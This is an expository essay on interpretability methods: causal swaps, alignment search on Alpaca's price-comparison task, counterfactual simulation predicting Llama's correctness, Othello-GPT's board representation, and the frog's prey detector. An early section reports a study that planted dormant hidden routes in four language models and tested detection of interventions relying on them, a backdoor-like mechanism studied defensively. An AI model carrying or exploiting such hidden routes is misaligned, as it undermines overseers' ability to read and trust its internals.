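In the three-unit network, h1 and h3 always agree, so this approach would presumably put them in the same subspace. Swapping that subspace gives (5, 0, 5), which is a normal state, but the swap no longer shows which of the two units carries the signal.

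### Hidden routes planted on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which swaps in a real model work through a dormant route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such routes in four language models. The routes stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful swaps depended on them.

They first checked whether swaps that worked through a planted route produced less normal states than genuine swaps did. On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of distance from normal states scored only 0.21 to 0.46 at telling the two kinds of swap apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted-route swaps often produced states closer to normal than the genuine swaps did. The same is true in the three-unit network, where the spurious swap is about 2.4 from the nearest normal state and the swap of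 h3 is about 2.8.

This limits what researchers can conclude from reports of small divergence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested the language model Gemma 3 and found that the states at two neighbouring positions were equally close to normal. Patching one position restored 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence, while patching the other restored none. This difference is good evidence against general disruption, but a dormant route could still be responsible for the restored effect.

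In their own test, Liu and Chen record the normal range of each later MLP unit in runs that end in the same answer, then repeat the swap while forcing every unit to stay within its range. If the answer loses much of its support, the swap probably relied on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual units out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of values was abnormal.

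Alignment search was good at finding the planted routes. On the pronoun task, when these routes pushed units out of range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the routes. In GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal later activity cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the genuine directions, nearly all of its remaining successes used a planted route, even with the penalty.

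In models without planted routes, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on a grammar task after the researchers excluded the most obvious directions from the search. These results suggest the problem may be uncommon in ordinary use, but the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every unit stayed within range, and it doesn't cover routes through attention.

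### Controlling the output and using the direction

Someone who wants to steer a model may only need to know that changing a direction changes the output. The intervention can work through a dormant route, as long as it also works on new inputs. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 meets this standard well. The MLP direction gives only weak control because it shifts the model's preference but rarely changes its answer.

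Only the residual-stream direction has the further evidence needed to claim that GPT-2 uses it to keep track of the names. Its effect remains when researchers remove the disconnected part, and they know which heads write it and which read it. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested the route between these heads further by changing one of the earlier heads while holding a Name Mover head's output fixed. The Name Mover's effect on the answer changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so measurements of that head seem to remain reliable when the earlier one changes. They call the result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

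The two sides agree about the MLP direction more than their language suggests, since neither thinks GPT-2 stores the position of the names in that block. They still disagree about whether a signal that always cancels out is part of how a network works. More experiments of the same kind won't settle this, because the answer depends on which parts of the network count as real.

Even the residual-stream direction could represent either "the repeated name came first" or something closer to an instruction, "ignore the first name". The two always occur together in the sentences that Makelov and colleagues used. Researchers could separate them with prompts in which the repeated name is the right answer. If the direction still followed the name's position, the first description would be better, and if it followed the name to be ignored, the second would be.

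## A price comparison in Alpaca: predicting behaviour on new inputs

To find out what the name direction in GPT-2 represents, researchers would need new kinds of prompt. *Interpretability at Scale*, a 2023 study of a larger model, had already tested its results this way. It reported two yes-or-no variables in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers made by training the language model LLaMA to follow instructions. The team then changed the question in several ways and checked whether the variables kept their roles.

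Each prompt contained two amounts, such as $2.50 and $7.50, followed by the price of an item. Alpaca had to say yes if the price was between the two amounts and no otherwise, and it was right about 85% of the time. The team had trouble finding a suitable task because models of that size mostly failed at reasoning that needed an intermediate step.

### Four ways to compare prices

Here x is the price, L is the lower bound and U is the upper bound. The team tested four algorithms that always give the right answer. They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

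| Algorithm | Variables in the middle | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether x is above L | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether x is above L; whether x is below U | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint, (L + U) / 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket | L and U stored as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

One of the team's examples shows how a swap tests the second algorithm. In the first prompt, the price is $1.50, which is below both bounds, $2.50 and $7.50. In the second, the price is $9.50, which is above both bounds, $3.50 and $8.50. The correct answer to both is "no". Under the second algorithm, if the researchers copy "above the lower bound" from the second prompt into the first, both conditions hold and the answer should become "yes". Under the midpoint algorithm, copying the midpoint would change it from $5 to $6, and the answer should stay "no" because $1.50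 is still more than $2.50 from the midpoint.

The first two algorithms scored about as high as they could, given that Alpaca was right only 85% of the time. (IIA can exceed a model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.) Both algorithms can describe Alpaca, since a model that checks both bounds also checks the lower one. The scores were high around layer 10, a token or two after the price. They dropped over the next few tokens and were high again at the last token in later layers. The team concluded that Alpaca works out the two comparisons early and later copies the results to the place where it produces its answer.

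### Changing the question

The team next tested whether the same rotations worked on altered prompts. In the first test, they learned a rotation for the lower-bound variable using only the bounds $5.49 and $8.49, then tried it with $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 with the old bounds and 0.95 with the new ones. With the old bounds, "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is above $5.49" are either both true or both false, but with the new ones, a price of $4 makes only the first true. Since the swaps kept working, the variable seems to record how the price compares with whatever lower bound the prompt gives, rather than with $5.49 in particular.

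In another test, Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The best IIA was 0.83, nearly the same as before, so the variables in the middle layers don't simply mean "say yes". But the scores fell in the last few layers at the final token, where the directions found probably have more to do with the word Alpaca is about to produce. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as one about badgers brewing coffee, also made little difference (0.83).

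These tests also helped detect spurious results. When the team ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, the best IIA was 0.69, not much better than the 0.66 from always predicting the most common answer. With a different target, the search could find directions that made this model favour the words "dog" and "give", but IIA fell to zero on the altered prompts. The flexible maps for an untrained Pythia model failed on new names in much the same way.

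### When a mapping explains something

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a mapping explains more when it helps predict what a network does with new inputs. Tests of this kind matter for their view because a search trained on a small sample may find a variable that exists only within that sample.

Their example is the price task in another currency. Someone who understands the task knows it makes no difference whether all three amounts are in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. A model that uses the two-bound algorithm should handle lira too, provided it feeds the new amounts into the same two comparisons.

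Failure on new inputs can change the content that researchers assign to a state, as well as their confidence in the algorithm. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard say that if a child could compare faces but not arrows, we would conclude that the child's internal state represents sameness only within some limited domain, at best.

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare this with a stricter view, which they attribute to the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2007), that we are justified in calling something a representation only if it plays a pivotal role in how the system generalizes. On Shea's view, a contrived variable that explains no success on new inputs does not count as a representation. They consider this restriction sensible for anyone mainly interested in prediction. It also helps with questions about meaning, because it gives a reason to reject the surplus contents that come with unrestricted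 maps.

### Predicting when Llama will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether located variables help predict a model's behaviour. They tried to predict whether the 2024 language model Llama 3 8B would answer each question correctly. Besides the price task, they used the task with two names, a task about which country a city is in, multiple-choice exam questions, and a task in which Llama had to answer as if it had no knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

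Their more successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. The researchers use alignment search to locate a variable, such as "above the lower bound", using questions that Llama answers correctly.
2. They run Llama on a new question and record the activations in the variable's subspace.
3. They paste these activations into Llama's run on an old question and check whether the output is the one that the high-level model predicts.
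4. They repeat this with many old questions. The more often the prediction holds, the more likely they consider Llama's answer to the new question to be correct.

If Llama handles a new question in its usual way, the variable should work normally when moved to other prompts. If it doesn't, Llama probably reached its answer another way. The other method, value probing, trains a small classifier to read the variable's value and predicts that Llama will be right when the classifier is confident.

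Huang and colleagues compared these with two common approaches. One uses the probability that Llama gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe, usually at the last token of the prompt, on examples of right and wrong answers. They scored each method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

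The located variables had no clear advantage on ordinary questions. On the price task, the last-token probe scored 0.96, counterfactual simulation 0.91 and Llama's own confidence 0.80. The differences appeared when the researchers changed details that shouldn't matter. The table gives each approach's best score on four of the ten changes.

| Change to the question | Llama's confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
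|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names of Chinese poets instead of American names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Sample cities all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| An extra option that reads "The correct answer is A" | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was about 14% higher than those of earlier methods. The high-level model for the exam questions helped somewhat, even though it contained only the position of the right option and nothing about law or algebra.

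Counterfactual simulation can't recognize every kind of error. When there is only one variable between the question and the answer, the predicted output can simply be Llama's answer to the new question. If Llama stored the wrong country for a city in its usual format, the pasted activations would produce the same wrong country in other prompts, and the method would count a plain case of misrepresentation as a reliable answer. The method still scored 0.92 on the city task, which suggests that most of Llama's errors there were of another kind.

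### Signals that predict without a role in the answer

A barometer predicts storms without causing them, and a state inside a network might predict right answers without helping to produce them. Huang and colleagues found many such states in Llama. On ordinary questions, probes could predict correctness from many places in the network, but they could do so from only a few of these places after the questions changed. Most of those few also had a causal effect on the answer.

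Two exceptions were in the city task, where a probe on activity outside the located variable scored 0.81 when the prompt was in Japanese and 0.84 when the sample cities were all from one country. This activity may have contained traces of the country that the search had missed, or it may just have reflected how unusual the question was. Either way, a score well above chance on changed questions isn't enough to show that a state is part of the algorithm.

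How the researchers use a variable matters as well as where it is. After the currency changed, an ordinary probe on the located price variables scored 0.69, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.86. Most of the improvement in this case came from a test that probes don't include, which is checking what the variable does when pasted elsewhere.

Variables with a higher IIA were generally better predictors, but some in early layers had an IIA close to 1 and predicted poorly on changed questions. Huang and colleagues think Llama computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For example, Llama might compare the price with both bounds correctly but fail to carry the result through to the output. The early variable would then represent the comparison but not help predict Llama's mistakes. So successful prediction of correctness is a good reason to trust an account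 of the whole route from question to answer, but failed prediction is a poor reason to reject a claim about what one part of that route represents.

### Benchmarks for finding variables

Researchers now use shared tasks to compare methods for locating variables. In the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), participants submit a map and a location for a given variable, and the organizers measure each submission's IIA on test questions that participants can't see.

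The multiple-choice task is designed to distinguish a variable that represents the position of the right option from one that represents its letter. Suppose the right answer to one question is its second option, labelled B. In another question the options are labelled P, Q, R and S, and the right answer is the third, R. If a researcher copies the variable from the second question into the first, the model should answer "C" if the variable represents the position and "R" if it represents the letter. If both questions used the usual labels, A to D, both readings would predict "C".

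The table shows the IIA in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, as a percentage. The figures come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express activations as a few active features out of a very large set. Their training does not specify which variable to look for.

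| Variable | Selected units | Sparse autoencoder features | Alignment search | Best new entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 73 | 65 | 91 | 94 |
| Country of a city | 59 | 57 | 64 | 79 |
| The carried 1 in addition | 58 | 55 | 65 | 65 |

Alignment search was the best of the original methods, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary units. The new entries, both from one team, added non-linear steps to alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear map might learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls. The low scores for the carried 1 fit the other evidence that Llama doesn't add by carrying.

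Work on the benchmark has continued. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations partly by which region of the activation space they fall in. Its method found variables better than other methods that learn their features without a target variable, and was often competitive with methods that use one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) compared another method with alignment search, giving both the same number of dimensions. It also tested random subspaces of that size, a useful check on how much a meaningless part of the activity could achieve. Most of its scores for locating variables come from a single run.

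The benchmark's tests of generalization are less demanding than those of Huang and colleagues. In the task with two names, the hidden questions contain new names and objects, but the task and format stay the same. Mueller and colleagues also leave out every question that the model gets wrong, so a high score gives little evidence about whether a variable helps explain the model's mistakes.

### Numbers, prices and amounts

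Successful prediction favours one content over another only if the two lead to different predictions. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two iron filings, one of them magnetized. They look and weigh the same, but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, experiments on a network identify only a class of explanations that agree on everything researchers have tried. To tell whether a state represents sentiment or topic, researchers need texts in which one changes and the other stays the same.

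Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims about the insides of models in 50 papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence, often because a paper said that a component "encodes" something when an experiment had shown only that changing the component changes the output. The count depends on how literally one takes such verbs, which may just be the field's usual way of speaking. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating in advance the conditions under which a result should carry over to new inputs. It is still unclear whether researchers can work out such conditions for language models well enough to predict failures.

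In the price task, the new bounds distinguished "above the lower bound" from "above $5.49", and the new answer words distinguished both from "say yes". Changing the currency of all three amounts also rules out interpretations that apply only to dollars. But this change can't distinguish "this item costs more than the minimum" from "this number is larger than that one", because the higher price is still the larger number. Counterfactual simulation would give the same scores with either label, since it uses only the variable's effects and the rule for combining it with the other variable.

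A question with mixed units would distinguish a comparison of numbers from a comparison of prices. If the bounds are 2 and 8 dollars and the price is 5 cents, the number 5 is larger than 2, but the price is below the minimum. Researchers could copy the lower-bound variable from this question into an ordinary one and see whether it acts as "above" or "below". If it acts as "above", it represents a comparison of numbers, and the model must account for the units elsewhere or ignore them.

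*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) gives some reason to expect this result. It used alignment search and found that when language models compare quantities, differences in number and differences in unit each steer the decision. A model that works this way might have no single variable that represents which amount is larger, even though its answers about dollars would be the same as if it did.

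## A network trained on Othello moves: choosing the right description of the board

In the price task, the amounts and the answer suggested which variables to look for. The best variable is less obvious in a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers correctly guessed that the network keeps track of the board, but their first description of the board didn't match how the network encodes it.

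In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this has to pass.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 then C6, and the network had to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C5 is next to C6. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training.

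Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which showed that the network hadn't simply memorized games. But it might have relied on statistical shortcuts, so they looked inside it for a record of the board.

### Reading and editing the board

They trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later repeated this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and added a third kind of probe. It labels each disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belongs to the opponent. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

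| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | Not tried | 0.4% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a non-linear probe may have computed the board rather than read it from the network. But Li and colleagues' non-linear probes were wrong at least 25.4% of the time on an untrained network, so the probe can't have computed the board entirely on its own.

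To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. They chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers also receive information from before the edit.

Suppose black opens with C5. Black then has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, white has one on E4, and white can play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were white instead, white could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5. If the network uses its record of D5 to predict moves, changing that record to white should therefore remove C6 from its predictions and add B5, D3 and F5. No real game can reach the edited board, because black's first move always captures a disc and leaves white with only one.

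Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. They counted an error for each predicted move that was illegal on the edited board and each legal move the network missed. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. The results on unreachable boards are stronger evidence, because the network can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow those boards.

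### One position in two vocabularies

Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed, so they concluded that the network's record of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda and colleagues showed that it was linear under slightly different labels. Here is the position after C5 with both sets of labels. The last column shows what would change if it were black's turn with the same discs on the board.

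| Squares | Colour | White to move | Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5, D4, D5, E5 | Black | Theirs | Mine |
| E4 | White | Mine | Theirs |
| Legal moves | | C4, C6, E6 | E3, F3, F4 |

The relative labels suit the network's task better because the same rule then works for both players. A move is legal if it traps a line of "theirs" between the new disc and one of "mine". With black and white as the labels, the rule also depends on whose turn it is.

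We can also see why a linear probe for colour fails. Write *owner* as 1 for mine and −1 for theirs, *turn* as 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and *colour* as 1 for black and −1 for white. Then

colour = owner × turn

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, a × owner + b × turn + k, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The sums for the two kinds of black disc, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2k, and so do the sums for the two kinds of white disc, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So 2k would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. If the network stores owner and turn in separate directions, a linear probe can at best recognize empty squares and guess the colours. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so the probe would be right roughly three quarters of the time, which is what Nanda and colleagues found.

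The relative labels also made editing simpler. To turn one of "their" discs into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues just added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations h in every layer:

h′ = h + α × (direction for "mine")

Here α sets the strength of the edit. The edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors. The same "mine" direction works for black discs on black's turn and white discs on white's turn, which a "black" direction could not do.

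An alignment can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong high-level variable, even though the network contains a closely related one. Someone who allowed only linear maps and tried only black and white would have concluded that the network had no record of the board. The non-linear probe did recover the board, but it could convert one set of labels into the other, so its success didn't show that the labels were wrong. The two sets of labels contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. Geiger and colleagues call such a recoding a translation, and point out that one system can be divided into different sets of variables in this way.

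Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The opposite danger is that a researcher who may relabel the variables in any way until a linear probe works has nearly as much freedom as one who may use any map. The relabelling in Othello is more convincing because it applies a single rule to all 64 squares and works both on new games and in edits to the network's activations.

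A probe could also do fairly well by reading something simpler than the board, such as who first placed a disc on each square. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by working out how accurately each position could be predicted if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so it must also be reading the effects of captures.

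The label "mine", as Nanda and colleagues defined it, might still be wrong after a player passes. They treated black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs as "mine" on even-numbered ones, which matches "belongs to the player about to move" only until someone passes. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, yet *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network's prediction is legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass. This suggests that the network usually takes account of whose turn it really is. Training probes with both labellings on those positions would test this more directly.

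### Many local rules or one board

Some researchers who analysed the network in 2024 thought it had probably learned many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe one of the findings, a neuron in an early layer that fires after a capturing move and helps update the network's record of the captured discs.

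A local rule might be "if C6 is empty, D5 is theirs and E4 is mine, then C6 is legal". This isn't really an alternative to a record of the board, because the rule depends on the state of three squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its record of the board and then using that record to predict legal moves. Both steps could consist of many local rules.

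This two-step description is harder to fit to the later part of the game. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer in which the probes read every square correctly and the earliest in which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

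Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use shortcuts late in the game. Fewer squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so checking simple features of an empty square may be enough, such as whether it is on the border or surrounded by discs of the player about to move. But the record of the board still matters at this stage, since editing it in the second half of the game left an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network may use both methods at once, or make a rough prediction in early layers and correct it in later ones.

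Its mistakes could help settle this. Cao and colleagues found that the probability of an illegal move rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. If those moves are usually legal on the board the probes read, the network is misrepresenting the board and acting on the error without an experimenter's interference. If they are illegal on that board too, the shortcuts are probably at fault.

The edits also don't show that the network handles the board as a whole, since each one changes a single square. "The board" may only be our name for 64 separate variables. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) argues that a separate probe for each square misses some of the structure, because the square and the owner of its disc are distinct concepts.

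Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, give better evidence that these variables are about the state of the board and not just the list of moves. They trained networks on two sets of rules at once. In one variant of Othello, a move changes only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the same moves can lead to different boards in the two games. Directions learned from one game worked nearly as well for editing the other game's board. One component in the fourth layer contributed to the record almost only at squares where the two boards differed, which it couldn't do without taking account of the rules.

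In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues combined ordinary Othello with a copy with shuffled square names. The directions for the two games looked unrelated, but after a rotation their average similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The code for the board therefore doesn't depend on the squares' names. Their edits changed all eight layers at once, so they don't show which layers matter, and the edits may have been stronger than necessary.

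### Carrying the board over to new tasks

A network might use the board to predict moves and still make little use of it when learning something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this as follows:

1. They collected openings from Othello games and gave each distinct board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples.
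3. They had the network label other openings.
4. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels.

If the network relies on the board when it learns a new task, it should give the same label to any two openings that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to openings that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table shows the results for a transformer, the same general design as Othello-GPT, and for a newer design called Mamba.

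| Network | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, trained on moves | 0.682 | 0.728 |

The trained transformer's first choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time. But training hadn't made it any more likely to treat identical boards alike, and it distinguished different boards less well than before training. It was worse at telling different boards apart when they had the same legal moves, scoring 0.458, compared with 0.625 when their legal moves differed. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. They conclude that such networks tend to recover just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

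Another result from Vafa and colleagues gives more support to the idea that the network represents the board. They trained the networks to answer three new questions about each position. Earlier training on moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on whether there were more black or white discs, from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on a question about the edges. Vafa and colleagues emphasize that designs with better scores on the random labels tended to do better on these questions, but they compared only five designs.

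The two results may be compatible. A random label belongs to a whole board and is unrelated to any particular square, while the three new questions depend on adding up individual squares. A network with 64 separate variables would learn to answer the questions more easily. This doesn't fully explain why the network gave different labels to identical boards, since all 64 variables should be the same for both. But its activations also carry other information, such as the latest move, and a network that learns from only 100 examples may rely on that information instead.

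The choice of training games matters too. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared a network trained on random games with one trained on real championship games. When two openings led to the same board, the random-game network usually treated them alike, but the championship network failed to do so for most pairs. When the researchers replaced some moves with other legal ones, the random-game network still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship network failed immediately. *Representation in large language models* argues that a representation typically enables behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. By that standard, the evidence that the championship network represents the board is much weaker. Li and colleagues' probes also read the board less accurately in their own championship network, with an error rate of 9.4% at best.

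Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned the layout of the board. This result and the work of Chawla and colleagues make it unlikely that the original finding was specific to one network. They don't rebut the transfer results, though. Chawla and colleagues' networks shared one code between two games, but those networks were trained on both games from the start.

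### Having a map and making one

Transfer tests also raise the question of what we mean when we say a network has a model of the board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes the ability to use a representation from the ability to acquire a new one. Two systems could have the same correct map of six places and the same method of finding routes, and so give the same answer to every question about the map. If both then received reports of which places are connected in a different region, one might draw a new map from the reports while the other kept using the old one. No test on the first map could have revealed this difference.

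Wu distinguishes five achievements: tracking something, applying a structure one already has, acquiring a new structure from a full description, acquiring one from observations, and retaining it for later use. Evidence for one doesn't automatically support the next. Wu credits Othello-GPT with the second achievement because the edits show that it applies a record of the board when it predicts moves.

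The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that language models build world models, and that they understand the world to some extent. Wu accepts this if "understanding" means the demonstrated use of the board. The claim would need more evidence if "understanding" meant that the finished network could work out the rules of another game. Training did produce the record of the board, but that is an achievement of the network together with its training procedure. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the network as having learned a hidden model of both the rules and the board. This is compatible with Wu's view as long as "the rules" means the rules of Othello.

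The network constructs something new in every game, since it has to compute the position from a sequence of moves that may not have appeared in training. But it does this with rules fixed during training. Even Chawla and colleagues' networks, which identify from the moves which of two games they are processing, only distinguish between games they have already learned. Vafa and colleagues' tests involve new learning, but their results reflect the further training as well as the network.

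The evidence suggests that a network trained on random Othello games represents whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's disc. The network appears to use this information to predict legal moves, though probably alongside shortcuts late in the game. Nothing so far shows that it could do the same for an unfamiliar game. Othello-GPT can read only 59 moves at a time, one fewer than in a full game, which leaves little room to show it examples of another game without further training.

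## The frog's prey detector: fly, food or small dark moving thing

Researchers could compare descriptions of the Othello board by checking which one gave better probes and edits. Such tests don't seem to help with a case that philosophers have argued about for decades. When a fly passes a frog, cells in the frog's visual system fire and the frog snaps. The firing might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that something small and dark is moving. In the same-or-different network, people had already chosen what the inputs and outputs meant, so the middle units could inherit their content from those. Nobody chose a meaning for the frog's eye or tongue, so any content in the frog must come from somewhere else.

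### What the frog's eye responds to

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues compare this to flashing lights at a man who sends coded cloud reports to a weather station, in order to learn his code. They wanted to show the frog things that mattered to it, so they placed it in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and moved objects over the inner surface with a magnet on the outside.

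Most of the fibres fell into four groups. Some respond to any sharp edge, some only to moving edges, and some to dimming. The fourth group, which Lettvin and colleagues called convexity detectors, respond when a small dark object enters their part of the visual field. They keep firing if the object stops there, and fire most if it moves in jerks. They do not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark object. In one test, the team waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, and a convexity detector did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, it responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, it again did not respond.

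Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?" But their general rule was to name what a fibre measures after the quality that excites it most. By that rule, the fibre measures something like "small dark thing moving against its background", since an object on a magnet also excites it. The frog's behaviour fits both names. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move.

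### From the toad's eye to its tongue

The frogs in these experiments lay still, so the recordings showed what makes the fibres fire but not what the firing does. Jörg-Peter Ewert and coworkers have studied both questions in toads since the early 1960s. Ewert summarizes the results in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. The team moved black shapes around a toad and counted how often it turned towards them. A strip that moved lengthwise, like a worm, attracted the toad, but the same strip moving crosswise, which the laboratory called an "antiworm", did not. The response depends on the strip's orientation relative to its motion, so a horizontal strip counts as a worm when it moves sideways and as an antiworm when it moves up or down.

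The toad's retinal cells don't share this preference. Cells of a type called T5.2 do, and they are in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. Ewert's team gathered several kinds of evidence about what these cells do:

1. They recorded from T5.2 cells in toads that could move freely. A cell fired strongly just before the toad turned towards a wormlike strip. An antiworm produced only one or two spikes, and the toad stayed still.
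2. They stimulated the layer that contains these cells with an electrode. The toad behaved as if prey were present, although there was nothing to catch.
3. They traced the cells' axons from the part of the tectum that triggers snapping towards the neurons that control the jaw and tongue.
4. They damaged the pretectal thalamus, a nearby region that inhibits the tectum. The same T5.2 cell now fired strongly for the antiworm, and the toad turned towards it. Toads with this damage treat every moving object as prey and no longer flee from large ones.

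Some gaps remain. The electrode excites many cells at once, and Ewert thinks that several types of cell combine to trigger each movement.

*Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* describes more precise experiments on young zebrafish, in which researchers made the fish hunt by activating part of the tectum with light. After they killed one class of pretectal cells with a laser in 14 fish, the same light was much less likely to start a hunt. So the pretectum promotes hunting in zebrafish, whereas it inhibits hunting in toads. *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish* suggests that this difference may arise because toads select long objects moving lengthwise and zebrafish select small moving circles.

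With enough work of this kind, researchers could describe every step from the eye to the tongue and rule out some contents along the way. Landau and Keren point out that a causal chain contains many candidates for what a state represents, including the light that an object reflects and the image on the retina. Ewert's team tested the last of these by moving squares of different sizes around toads at different distances. In freely moving toads, the retinal cells responded according to the size of the image, but the tectal cells responded according to the size of the object. "Small image on the retina" is therefore a poor description of what the tectal cells represent. But researchers can't use such a test to decide between "food" and "small dark moving thing", because the cells would respond to a piece of cardboard in either case.

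### The disjunction problem

The simplest informational account is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that this makes error impossible. Landau and Keren give the example of a brain state that dogs normally cause, but that a horse also causes in poor light. On this account, the state represents "dog or horse in poor light", so it is accurate when a horse causes it. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The frog's signal would likewise represent "fly, or black disc, or anything else that sets off the signal".

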